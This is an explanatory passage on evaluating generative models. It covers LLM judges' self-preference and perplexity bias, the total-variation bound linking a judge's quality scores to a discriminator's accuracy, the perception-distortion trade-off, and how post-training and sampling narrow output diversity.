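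Pombal and colleagues used unit tests as the standard instead of human preferences. For tests that a program failed, they measured how often the judge predicted it would pass. They then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for unrelated models' programs, so a judge that was equally lenient toward all programs would score 1. The ratio was between 1 and 2 for most judges and about 20 for GPT-5.

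That ratio is less alarming than it looks because it is relative to a small number. GPT-5's error rate on its own programs can't exceed 100%, so its rate for unrelated models must have been 5% or less. The errors may also arise because a model misreads a problem when it writes a faulty program, then misreads it the same way when it judges that program. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses one model both to write code and to judge it will overestimate the code's quality. The same bias appeared on medical conversations, where there were no mechanical checks and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges did.

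Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably worse when judges compared two outputs, as they do to produce win rates, than when they rated a single output or worked through a checklist. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### The dispute over predictable text

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text, which they measure by perplexity. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to each successive token:

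perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token, given the preceding text))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity under that model.

To test the idea, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often people and model judges chose the first answer. Four of six open models favored the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. Once perplexity was taken into account, whether a judge had written the answer itself made little difference for most of the judges. Newer Llama models also responded to perplexity more than people did. But the explanation remains untested for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were not available.

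Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimated how much judges favor text from models in their own family. The estimated effect fell by 61% after an adjustment for how predictable the judge found each text. According to the paper, some common cause might make the text both easier to predict and more highly rated. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Even when that difference was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

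A preference for predictable text is not always a mistake. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared human ratings with the scores that models gave when asked and with the perplexity of the text. On qualities of the writing itself, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, against 0.44 for the models' scores. On conversations, its correlation was only 0.19, against more than 0.42 for the scores.

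Stories are a harder case because a predictable story may be fluent but dull. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 115 volunteers rated the stories for eleven qualities without being told who wrote them. The table shows average ratings out of 5 for four of the qualities.

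| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities, but the readers did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so those scores could not show a developer which of the five models wrote best. Its ratings also tended to rise as perplexity fell. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased toward machine-written stories.

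The table supports a weaker conclusion. On average, readers also rated the AI stories higher on every quality except surprise, and for creativity their gap was about the same size as the judge's (0.11 points against 0.10). The judge's gap was statistically significant partly because its ratings varied less, while each story had only about two ratings from readers. For fluency and authenticity, the judge's gap was two or three times as large as the readers', which is better evidence of bias. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the study offered every story in both Italian and English. Anyone who read a human story in Italian read a translation by Google's Gemini, which may have made it seem more like the AI stories.

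The link between the judge's ratings and perplexity is also uncertain. AI stories usually have lower perplexity, so if a judge rated them higher for any reason, its ratings would correlate with low perplexity even if predictability had no effect on them. Among the AI stories alone, the judge's ratings rose very slightly with perplexity, though there was little variation left to explain.

Post-training, the series of steps that turns a raw language model into an assistant, is known to make a model's writing more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) tested whether it also makes the model prefer predictable writing when acting as a judge. The study used two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Every version wrote stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

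After training, the models' stories were more predictable, but their judging had hardly changed. As measured by a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much a judge's probability of choosing a story as "better" rises when the story is more predictable and the lengths are equal. For a difference of one nat per token (a nat is a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms), the untrained OLMo-2 model was 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, and the fully trained one 6.9 points. For the average pair, which differed by only 0.4 nats per token, training added about half a point. Zephyr was slightly more likely to choose the less predictable story, before and after training.

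With only ten prompts, the estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of about 5 points on the most unequal pairs. Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so the effect of predictability can't be separated from the effects of other changes made by training. Because no model judged its own family's stories, the experiment doesn't directly test self-preference.

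These findings are compatible with those of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people and did not examine when the preference arose. The OLMo-2 model already favored predictable stories before further training, which suggests that some of the preference comes from the initial training on large amounts of text. But Zephyr's results show that a model can learn to write more predictably without developing a matching preference as a judge. The Llama judge in Tutone and colleagues' study was ten times as large as these models and may behave differently.

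The evidence suggests that judges respond to more than machine-like style. Models wrote all the programs in Pombal and colleagues' coding test, so a general preference for machine style could not have helped GPT-5 predict which ones would pass. When asked which was better, every version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr preferred an intact story to the same words in random order at least 88% of the time. Among the human stories in Tutone and colleagues' study, where no machine style was present, the judge's creativity ratings still agreed weakly with the readers' (rank correlation 0.23), but its surprise ratings had almost no correlation with theirs (0.01).

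The wording of the question can affect a judge's choice more than any bias toward predictable text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was "more creative", both untrained models still chose the intact story, but every trained version failed the test. Most of them usually picked whichever text came first. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual".

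Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, to test whether a judge's preference for the more predictable story was a mistake. They made Zephyr's word choices more random and, separately, selected the less predictable of its ordinary stories. Both methods produced some stories that contradicted themselves. The researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable one in six, so a judge with the same preferences would have agreed with them.

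## What each score implies about the other

If a model's outputs are better or worse than human work on average, a good enough discriminator can tell the two apart, because the averages can't differ unless the outputs do. But a discriminator may also easily tell them apart when their average quality is the same, and when the quality does differ, the discriminator's accuracy doesn't show which is better.

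### The quality-gap bound

Suppose a judge gives every output a score q(x) between 0 and 1. The *quality gap* is the model's average score minus the reference source's:

gap = Σ m(x) q(x) − Σ r(x) q(x)

Whichever source scores higher, the size of the gap is at most TV. The proof divides each distribution into a part that the two sources share and a part that they don't. For each output, the shared probability is the smaller of m(x) and r(x). Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows that these smaller values add up to 1 − TV. The rest takes three steps:

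1. The shared part adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels out of the gap.
2. The remainder of each distribution has a total probability of TV. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the remainder adds between 0 and TV to that source's average.
3. Two numbers between 0 and TV can't differ by more than TV.

For a judge with a different scale, the limit is TV multiplied by the range of the scores. In the story-endings example, the ratings ran from 5 to 8 and TV was 0.20, so each model's average could differ from the human average by at most 0.6 points, and both differed by 0.5.

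*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the same inequality to AI detectors at universities. It treats a detector as a function that gives each essay a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flagging it. The share of AI essays it flags can exceed the share of student essays it flags by at most TV. The proof doesn't depend on what the number stands for, so it also works for a mark between 0 and 1.

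This bound also holds for a bad judge. If a judge scores a model 0.3 higher than human writers only because it favors long answers, TV is still at least 0.3, since length alone would separate the two sources. A developer who doesn't trust a judge's scores as a measure of quality can therefore still use them as evidence of detectability. The judge must not know who wrote each output, because a judge that knew could score two identical stories differently.

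The bound implies that no model can be both better than human writers on average and indistinguishable from them. A model whose average quality is 0.2 above its reference must have a TV of at least 0.2, so the best discriminator would be right at least 60% of the time. The bound also limits how much the two scores can conflict when a model is close to its reference. If two versions of a model each have a TV of 0.05 from the reference, their average quality can differ by at most 0.10.

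An accuracy of 55% implies that the quality gap is at most 0.10 only if the discriminator is optimal. Limiting the gap requires an upper bound on TV, and a real discriminator's accuracy gives only a lower bound.

### Four sources of known quality

Suppose every story is excellent (worth 1), ordinary (0.5) or bad (0), and stories at the same level are impossible to tell apart. The frequencies below are invented.

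| Source | Excellent | Ordinary | Bad | Average quality | TV from human writers | Best discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 80% |

The story distributions for human writers and Model A overlap by 0.1 on excellent stories and 0.6 on ordinary ones, which adds 0.40 to both averages. The remaining human stories (0.1 excellent and 0.2 bad) add 0.10 to the human average, and Model A's remaining stories (0.3 ordinary) add 0.15 to its average. The averages therefore differ by only 0.05, although TV would allow a difference of 0.3.

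If the company replaces Model A with Model B, the best discriminator's accuracy falls from 65% to 55%, and average quality falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Model A is easy to detect largely because it never writes a bad story. Model B writes bad stories somewhat more often than people do, so its mix of stories is closer to theirs and its average quality is lower.

Replacing Model A with Model C has the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 80% and quality to 0.90. The optimal discriminator now labels every excellent story as the model's, because Model C writes excellent stories four times as often as people do. A developer who read the higher accuracy as a sign of worse writing would reject Model C, the best model in the table.

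The discriminator in this example is optimal and the judge is never wrong, yet their scores conflict after both changes. A conflict alone therefore does not show that either score is faulty. It can arise whenever the reference source produces work of uneven quality, because a model can then move away from the reference by dropping its worst outputs.

Detectability doesn't imply a quality gap of any size. A model that wrote only ordinary stories would match the human average of 0.50 exactly, but its TV would be 0.4 and the best discriminator would be right 70% of the time. When a gap exists, you can't tell from TV whether the model is better or worse than the human average, as with the two models in the story-endings example.

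Real stories at the same level of quality differ in other ways, so their TV would be higher than in the table. Model B could easily be the most detectable of the three if it had a habit that no human writer shared.

Model C also shows that a common assumption about progress has a limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) assumes that more advanced language models come closer to the distribution of human text, and reports some evidence for it. The paper compares four sizes of GPT-2 with the WebText collection of web pages. Because there are far too many possible texts to count, it sorts tokens into five groups and estimates TV from the sequences of groups. The estimate fell as the models grew. But five groups hide most of the differences between texts, and GPT-2 was still learning to imitate text of ordinary quality. By the quality-gap bound,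 TV must eventually rise again if a model's average quality pulls further and further ahead of its reference's.

### Using a judge as a discriminator

If a judge prefers the human text in 78% of pairs, picking the judge's favorite identifies the human text 78% of the time. Damani and colleagues reported a 22% win rate for their combined training, so their judge's preferences could have identified the human story 78% of the time.

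The quality-gap bound already gives a minimum for TV, because a win rate is an average of ratings between 0 and 1. The reference source would average 50% against itself and the model averages 22%, so TV is at least 0.28. Sadasivan and colleagues prove a tighter bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When a judge picks its favorite from a random pair of one machine text and one human text, its success rate is an AUROC.

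The derivation starts with a detector that flags every text whose score passes some cut-off. By the quality-gap bound, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Plotting the first share against the second for every possible cut-off gives a curve inside a square with sides of length 1, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. The curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal, so it can't enter a triangle in the top left corner whose two shorter sides are 1 − TV. The triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula.

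Solving for TV gives:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.78 implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √0.44, or about 0.34, so the best discriminator would classify at least 67% of single stories correctly.

Sadasivan and colleagues also construct a case in which the bound is exact. Suppose that 34% of human stories are of kinds the model never writes, 34% of the model's are of kinds people never write, and the remaining 66% of each follow the same distribution. Both stories in a pair come from the shared kinds 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), and the judge can then only guess. In the other 56% of pairs, the judge can identify the source of at least one story and is always right. Since it also guesses correctly in half of the 44%, it is right 78% of the time overall. A discriminator that sees one story at a time is certain about 34% of them and guesses the other 66%, so it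 is right 67% of the time. The judge's figure is higher because it sees two stories at once, so a developer shouldn't compare the two percentages directly.

The bound also covers judges that compare two texts directly without scoring either. The best possible way to find the human text in a pair is to calculate r(x)/m(x) for each and choose the text with the higher ratio. That ratio is a score for a single text, so the bound applies to it.

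| Preferred source's win rate | TV is at least | Best accuracy on single outputs is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.11 | 55% |
| 70% | 0.23 | 61% |
| 78% | 0.34 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 78% |
| 98% | 0.80 | 90% |

A judge's preference implies a minimum TV whichever source the judge prefers. In Rosmine's comparison, a judge preferred the well-known models' texts to human ones 92% to 98% of the time, which would put TV at 0.60 or more.

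Suppose a judge picks out the human story 78% of the time, while a discriminator does no better than chance on the same stories. The discriminator is missing a difference that the judge detects, so a developer shouldn't take the discriminator's score as a sign that the model matches human writing. If the judge scores each story separately, the developer already has a better discriminator, because some cut-off on the judge's scores must classify at least 67% of the stories correctly.

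The discriminator's accuracy implies much less about the judge's win rate. If a discriminator is right 95% of the time and the judge's win rate is 50%, the judge may have missed a real difference in quality, or the discriminator may be using a difference unrelated to quality. The 78% figure is also ambiguous. The judge has found a real difference between the two sources, but if it merely prefers longer stories, that difference might not matter to readers.

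Hashimoto and colleagues built discriminators from human ratings and measured how much they missed. Systems wrote the last sentence of a short story, and twenty crowd workers rated how typical each sentence was. For one system, which reused the most relevant sentence from its training data, a classifier given only the average ratings identified the source of about 76% of the sentences. When also given the system's probability of producing each sentence, it made almost no errors. The ratings alone implied a TV of at least about 0.53, but the true value was apparently close to 1. These figures are approximate because the test used only 100 human sentences and 100 from the system.

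### Conditions for the comparison

One score tells us about the other only if the judge and the discriminator compare the model's stories with the same reference source. If the judge compared them with popular Reddit fiction and the discriminator compared them with school essays, we could not infer anything about the discriminator's score from the 78%.

Both sources should also respond to the same prompts. Otherwise the judge might prefer the human stories because their prompts were more interesting. With shared prompts, 0.34 is a lower bound on the average TV between human and model stories written for the same prompt. The discriminator has to see the prompt too, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' definition of the optimal discriminator. If the model wrote human-like stories that ignored their prompts, a judge could penalize them, but even an optimal discriminator would stay at chance if it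 couldn't see the prompts.

The judge and the discriminator must also see the same number of texts at a time, because more texts from one source make detection easier. If a judge read ten stories by each author before choosing, its 78% would give a minimum TV for sets of ten stories, and a discriminator that saw one story might do little better than chance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) calculates this effect for independent texts, but Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are often correlated, so a developer can't treat one long story as many separate samples.

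The scores are also subject to sampling error. Damani and colleagues had 200 test prompts. With one comparison per prompt, an observed win rate of 78% is compatible with a true rate between about 72% and 84%. At the lower end, TV would be at least 0.26 and the best discriminator's accuracy at least 63%. Measuring the discriminator's accuracy also requires a large enough test set.

A more technical objection is that TV is, strictly speaking, close to 1 for every model. Language models choose their words with pseudorandom numbers, which a program generates from a starting value, or seed. A 64-bit seed allows at most about 18 quintillion different stories per prompt, a tiny fraction of all possible stories, and a person would almost never write one of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised this point against the AUROC bound, which is useless if TV is always near 1. Sadasivan and colleagues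 reply that no efficient program could exploit the difference without knowing the seed, and they prove a version of the bound that counts only differences an efficient program can detect. A model judge is an efficient program, so the minimum of 0.34 still holds, and it refers to differences that a practical discriminator could find.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

In the four-source example, the scores conflict because people sometimes write bad stories. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that the scores can also conflict when the reference is perfect. The paper studies image restoration, in which a program estimates an original image from a damaged version, such as a noisy photograph. *Distortion* is the average difference between the restored image and the original. *Perceptual quality* is how much the restored image looks like a real one, whatever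 the original was, and the paper links it to the best possible accuracy at telling restored images from real ones. Perceptual quality is therefore a discriminator's score, despite its name, and distortion acts as the quality judge because it compares each output with the right answer.

A coin toss illustrates why the two conflict. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin that counts as +1 or −1, hides the result, and asks a program to report the value without any evidence. The judge penalizes the program by the square of its error. The discriminator sees a number and guesses whether it came from the program or from a real coin.

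| Strategy | Average squared error | TV from a real coin | Best discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Report 0 half the time, otherwise +1 or −1 at random | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Report +1 or −1 at random | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Always report +1 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |

Suppose a model reports the toss of a fair coin whose sides are marked 1 and −1. If it always reports 0, its squared error is always 1, and the discriminator never mistakes the report for a real toss because no real coin shows 0. If it reports 1 or −1 at random, it is right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half. Its average squared error rises to 2, but nobody can distinguish its report from a real toss.

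No strategy can do well on both scores. Without evidence, the average squared error is 1 plus the average square of the reported number. A real coin produces only +1 or −1, so a fraction of at least 1 − TV of the reports must be one of those values, and the error is at least 2 − TV. The first three strategies achieve this minimum, so a program that uses one of them can improve one score only by worsening the other. Always reporting +1 is a poor strategy because the mixed strategy is equally detectable and has a lower error.

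Blau and Michaeli prove that a similar limit exists for any measure of distortion. As the allowed distortion increases, the lowest achievable TV falls or stays the same. The curve is also convex, so the better a program already does on one measure, the more it has to give up on the other to improve further. For example, a very accurate program has to become much more detectable to gain a little more accuracy.

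They also show that an undetectable program's squared error need be no more than twice the minimum. The program can achieve this by drawing an image at random from the possible originals, weighted by their probability given the damaged image. The true original follows the same distribution, so the error is the difference between two independent draws. The average square of that difference is twice the variance, and the variance is the minimum error. The coin example reaches this limit, with an error of 2 for the undetectable guess and a minimum of 1.

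Evidence usually reduces the extra error a program must accept to become undetectable. Suppose the program receives a hint that is right 90% of the time. It minimizes its error, at 0.36, by reporting +0.8 or −0.8, which a real coin never shows. If it repeats the hint instead, its reports are half +1 and half −1, exactly like a real coin's, and its error is 0.40, only 0.04 higher.

That changes if the discriminator is also given the hint. A real coin differs from the hint 10% of the time and the program's output never does, so the best discriminator would be right 55% of the time. To match the coin, the program would have to output the opposite of the hint at random in 10% of cases, which would raise its error to 0.72, twice the minimum. Similarly, a discriminator that is given the prompt is harder to fool than one that is given only the answer.

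Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't remove the conflict. If a loaded coin lands heads 60% of the time, a program scores best by always guessing heads. It is then right 60% of the time, but the best discriminator can tell its guesses from real tosses 70% of the time. If the program guesses heads in a random 60% of cases, nobody can distinguish its guesses from real tosses, but it is right only 52% of the time. Blau and Michaeli observed both kinds of failure when they restored noisy pictures of handwritten digits, some of which were blank. Minimizing squared error produced blurry digits, and choosing the most probable image produced too many blanks, especially as the noise increased. Similarly, in the Smart Reply case, people preferred replies from a search for the most probable text, but random draws were harder to detect.

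The theorem applies when a right answer exists and the model is unsure of it. A story has no hidden original to recover, so the trade-off does not directly explain why a story judge and a discriminator disagree. The theorem fits tasks closer to restoration, including compression. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how the theory extends Blau and Michaeli's work by adding a limit on how much information the program receives. In the fair-coin example, the program receives no information about how the coin landed. One bit would be enough to specify the result and remove the trade-off.

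Even where the theorem applies, a conflict may be avoidable. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge images fourfold, using a standard formula to rate how natural the results looked. No program combined very low distortion with very natural images. Among the programs closest to that combination, those with lower distortion produced less natural images, but programs further away could improve in both respects. The formula is only a proxy for the optimal discriminator, so the comparison shows the shape of the trade-off better than its exact position. When one score improves and the other worsens, a developer can't assume that the trade-off forced this, because a different change to the model might have improved both.

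## Judged better but easier to tell from human work

Version J, which the story company trained on a judge's preferences, won more often than the original model but was also easier to tell from human work. A result like this could have at least four causes, which call for different responses.

| Cause | Why the judge's score rises | Why the discriminator's accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Lost diversity | The model avoids risky choices and makes fewer mistakes | Some kinds of human story have disappeared |
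| Harmless marks | The stories improve in some unrelated way | The stories share a habit that readers don't mind |
| Output above the reference | The stories are better than most human ones | Few people write that well |
| A judge that favors machine-like style | The stories contain more of that style | The style identifies the model |

Several of these causes can operate at once. If the judge's taste is the only one, the stories may not have improved at all.

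### Lost diversity

A developer can make a model's output more predictable without retraining by lowering its *sampling temperature*. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p. At temperature t, the chance of drawing the word is proportional to p^(1/t), so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one word has a 10% chance and the only alternative has 90%, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the 10% to about 4%. Unlikely words include many mistakes, but also some unusual choices that a person might have made.

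Hashimoto and colleagues measured both effects on a model that wrote headlines for news stories, using the same method as for the story endings. One classifier used only the crowd workers' average typicality ratings, and another also used the model's probabilities. Each score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 0 means the classifier is always right and 1 means it does no better than chance. The score from ratings alone is HUSE-Q, and the score from both is HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation).

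| Temperature | HUSE-Q | Accuracy from ratings alone | HUSE | Accuracy from ratings and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 71% | 0.53 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 54% | 0.26 | 87% |

At a temperature of 1.0, the model sometimes wrote nonsense, such as a headline about vaccines that were "effective against go-it-alone study says". Raters gave that headline 2.6 and the human one 4.3. At 0.7, the ratings barely distinguished the model's headlines from human ones, but the model was very unlikely to write some headlines that people wrote. One was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", about a football team that had dismissed its president and general manager. The model rarely produced the phrase "front office" and wrote a plainer headline instead. Raters gave both headlines 4.3, so their ratings could not show that the model was unlikely to write the human one.

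The same temperature change in a chatbot raised HUSE-Q from 0.56 to 0.92, while HUSE fell only from 0.56 to 0.49. How much diversity was lost therefore depended on the task.

HUSE-Q rises as the ratings of human and model headlines become harder to separate, so unlike an average rating, it would fall if raters scored the model's headlines well above the human ones. The raters also scored how typical each headline was, which is not the same as how good it was. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to estimate how often people would write each sentence, and on a set of Reddit sentences the ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the actual frequency. A brilliant but unusual headline might therefore get a low rating. Strictly speaking, HUSE-Q is the score of a discriminator that uses only the raters' scores. Most readers would probably agree that the headlines improved, because the lower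 temperature removed garbled ones, but HUSE-Q alone doesn't establish that.

A model can lose nearly all its diversity without any single output looking wrong. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe a model that is only a lookup table of training images. Its output looks convincing because every image is real. But it assigns almost no probability to anything outside the table, so it does very badly on log-likelihood, the average log probability a model assigns to real images it hasn't seen.

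Their argument concerns likelihood, but a discriminator's accuracy is also easy to calculate. Suppose the table holds 10,000 images, the model picks from them at random, and no new real image ever matches one in the table. No visual feature separates the two sources, so a discriminator can tell them apart only by memorizing the table. After training on 5,000 of the model's outputs, it would have seen about 39% of the stored images. If it attributed those to the model and all others to the real source, it would be right about 70% of the time. After 50,000 outputs, it would be right more than 99% of the time. A discriminator that could not memorize images would do no better than chance.

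Log-likelihood can't replace the quality judge either. Theis and colleagues consider a model that produces random noise 99% of the time and draws from an excellent model the other 1%. Its log-likelihood is lower than the excellent model's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Log-likelihoods can differ by thousands between models of even very small images, so the mostly noisy model would score almost as well as the excellent one.

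### People and classifiers notice different things

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared three ways of drawing text from GPT-2. Top-k sampling allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling kept the most probable tokens until their probabilities added up to 96%. The third method allowed every token. For each method, the researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, a pre-trained language model, on 250,000 machine-written excerpts and 250,000 human-written ones from the web. University students also worked through ten examples, then guessed whether a person or a machine had written each excerpt in a smaller set. The table gives accuracy on excerpts of 192 tokens.

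| Sampling method | BERT classifier | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 77% |
| All tokens allowed | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the easiest for the classifier to tell from human writing, although raters found it the hardest. It relied too heavily on common words. In Ippolito and colleagues' counts, the 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of top-k output, while human text needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. A reader is unlikely to notice this in one excerpt. The raters did notice drifting topics and false statements, such as one that called Atlanta the information hub of "the nation's capital".

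The raters guessed whether a person or a machine wrote each excerpt, but did not rate its quality. Ippolito and colleagues infer quality from these guesses when they conclude that developers face a trade-off between perceived quality and ease of automatic detection. The inference is reasonable where raters recognized machine text by its errors, but a dull passage without errors could fool a rater and still be poor writing. The results also don't show a steady trend across the three methods. Nucleus sampling removes the least likely tokens, yet the raters identified nucleus text at least as accurately as text drawn from all tokens. They judged only 50 excerpts from each method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

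A developer who kept an old detector would have wrongly concluded that switching to top-k sampling made text harder to detect. A classifier trained on text sampled from all tokens was right 82% of the time on similar text but only 48% of the time on top-k text. A classifier trained on top-k text was right about that text 90% of the time.

### Whether post-training still narrows output

GPT-2 had no post-training, but in current models post-training can make the outputs less varied even when the sampling settings stay the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They drew sixteen answers to each prompt on fifteen tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

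On story prompts, the two fully post-trained versions beat the base model (the model before post-training) in more than 97% of comparisons, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. But their diversity of meaning fell by about 63%, from 6.9 to about 2.6 on the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct outputs a set contains. Their wording, however, became more varied. For one version, a measure of the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that diversity had improved.

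Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity and did not train a discriminator. They compared against the base model, which can be more or less varied than people are, so their results don't show how far either version was from human writers.

Some of the lost diversity had consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks whose answers a program could check. The table shows how much of the original loss remained.

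| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

On HumanEval, then, the model had mostly stopped writing programs that fail, which few developers would want anyway. Model A in the four-source example also became detectable because it stopped producing bad outputs. Nobody can repeat the calculation for stories, because there is no set of correct stories to measure.

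The training data affected when the narrowing happened. The Think version learned from the answers of two other models and lost 62% of its average diversity during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The Instruct version learned from more sources. It was 38% below the base model after that stage and lost another 23 points when trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept about 93% of that diversity on average. On stories, they kept nearly all of it but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model.

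Two other studies suggest that developers can avoid some of this loss. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, agree that supervised fine-tuning often narrows what a model writes about. They pre-train the model on documents paired with descriptions of their content and preserve the variety of those descriptions during post-training. The model then draws a description at random and writes text to fit it. They report that this loses up to six times less diversity than ordinary fine-tuning.

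Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that models are not always less varied than people. They measured *collision*, the probability that two answers to the same prompt match (or, for computer programs, their average similarity), and divided the model's collision by the human figure. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. They tested four models with two to four billion parameters. On opinion surveys, three of the four began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some model output was more varied than the human solutions.

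Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions, but that result applies to training that imitates people. Skobelev and colleagues note that training on preferences can narrow output for reasons that more data won't remove. They cite a 2025 finding that people comparing answers tend to favor the more conventional one, even when the answers are equally correct.

A difference in collision rates also sets a minimum level of detectability. Suppose two people give the same answer to a question 10% of the time, while two draws from a model match 29% of the time. A discriminator is given two answers from the same source and attributes matching answers to the model and all others to people. It is right for 29% of the model's pairs and 90% of the human pairs, or 59.5% on average. The total variation distance between the distributions of model pairs and human pairs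 is therefore at least 0.19.

The minimum for the best achievable accuracy is lower when a discriminator sees one answer at a time. If the total variation distance for single answers is TV, the distributions of pairs overlap by at least (1 − TV)². Here they overlap by at most 0.81, so TV is at least 0.10 and the best achievable accuracy is at least 55%.

### Harmless marks

Some differences identify a model without affecting anything its readers want. One arose by accident in the GPT-2 experiments. When the model wrote without a prompt under top-k sampling, its first token always came from the same 40 tokens, so the BERT classifier could identify the source of a two-token excerpt with about 90% accuracy. When Ippolito and colleagues gave the model one token of human text to start from, that accuracy fell to about 65%. No reader of one excerpt would mind that its first word came from a short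 list, although someone who read thousands might notice the lack of variety.

On 192-token excerpts, the human token lowered accuracy by only six points because the classifier had plenty of other evidence. Removing one mark may therefore leave a discriminator nearly as accurate as before.

A telltale feature can also hide a real improvement. Suppose human writers and a company's model both use curly quotation marks in 30% of their stories. The company then fine-tunes the model on well-edited fiction. The new version writes better plots, which raises the judge's score, but it also uses curly quotation marks in every story. A discriminator that used only the quotation marks would now be right about all of the model's stories and 70% of the human ones. On equal numbers of each, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 85%.

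The company can test this explanation by converting all quotation marks to straight ones and training a new discriminator on both versions. If accuracy returns to its earlier level, the punctuation accounted for the rise. If accuracy stays high, something else in the stories must identify the model.

Even a trivial mark can stop being harmless if readers learn to associate it with machines and stop reading.

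### Output above the reference

A model can also be easy to identify because it performs better than people do. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replied that a machine built for the imitation game would deliberately make mistakes. In his sample conversation, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

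Suppose people get 95% of such sums right and a machine gets them all right. A discriminator that saw only whether a single answer was correct would be right at most 52.5% of the time. On a sheet of 50 sums, a person would have about an 8% chance of a perfect score, so a discriminator that attributed every perfect sheet to the machine would be right about 96% of the time. Deliberate mistakes would make the machine harder to detect but worse at arithmetic.

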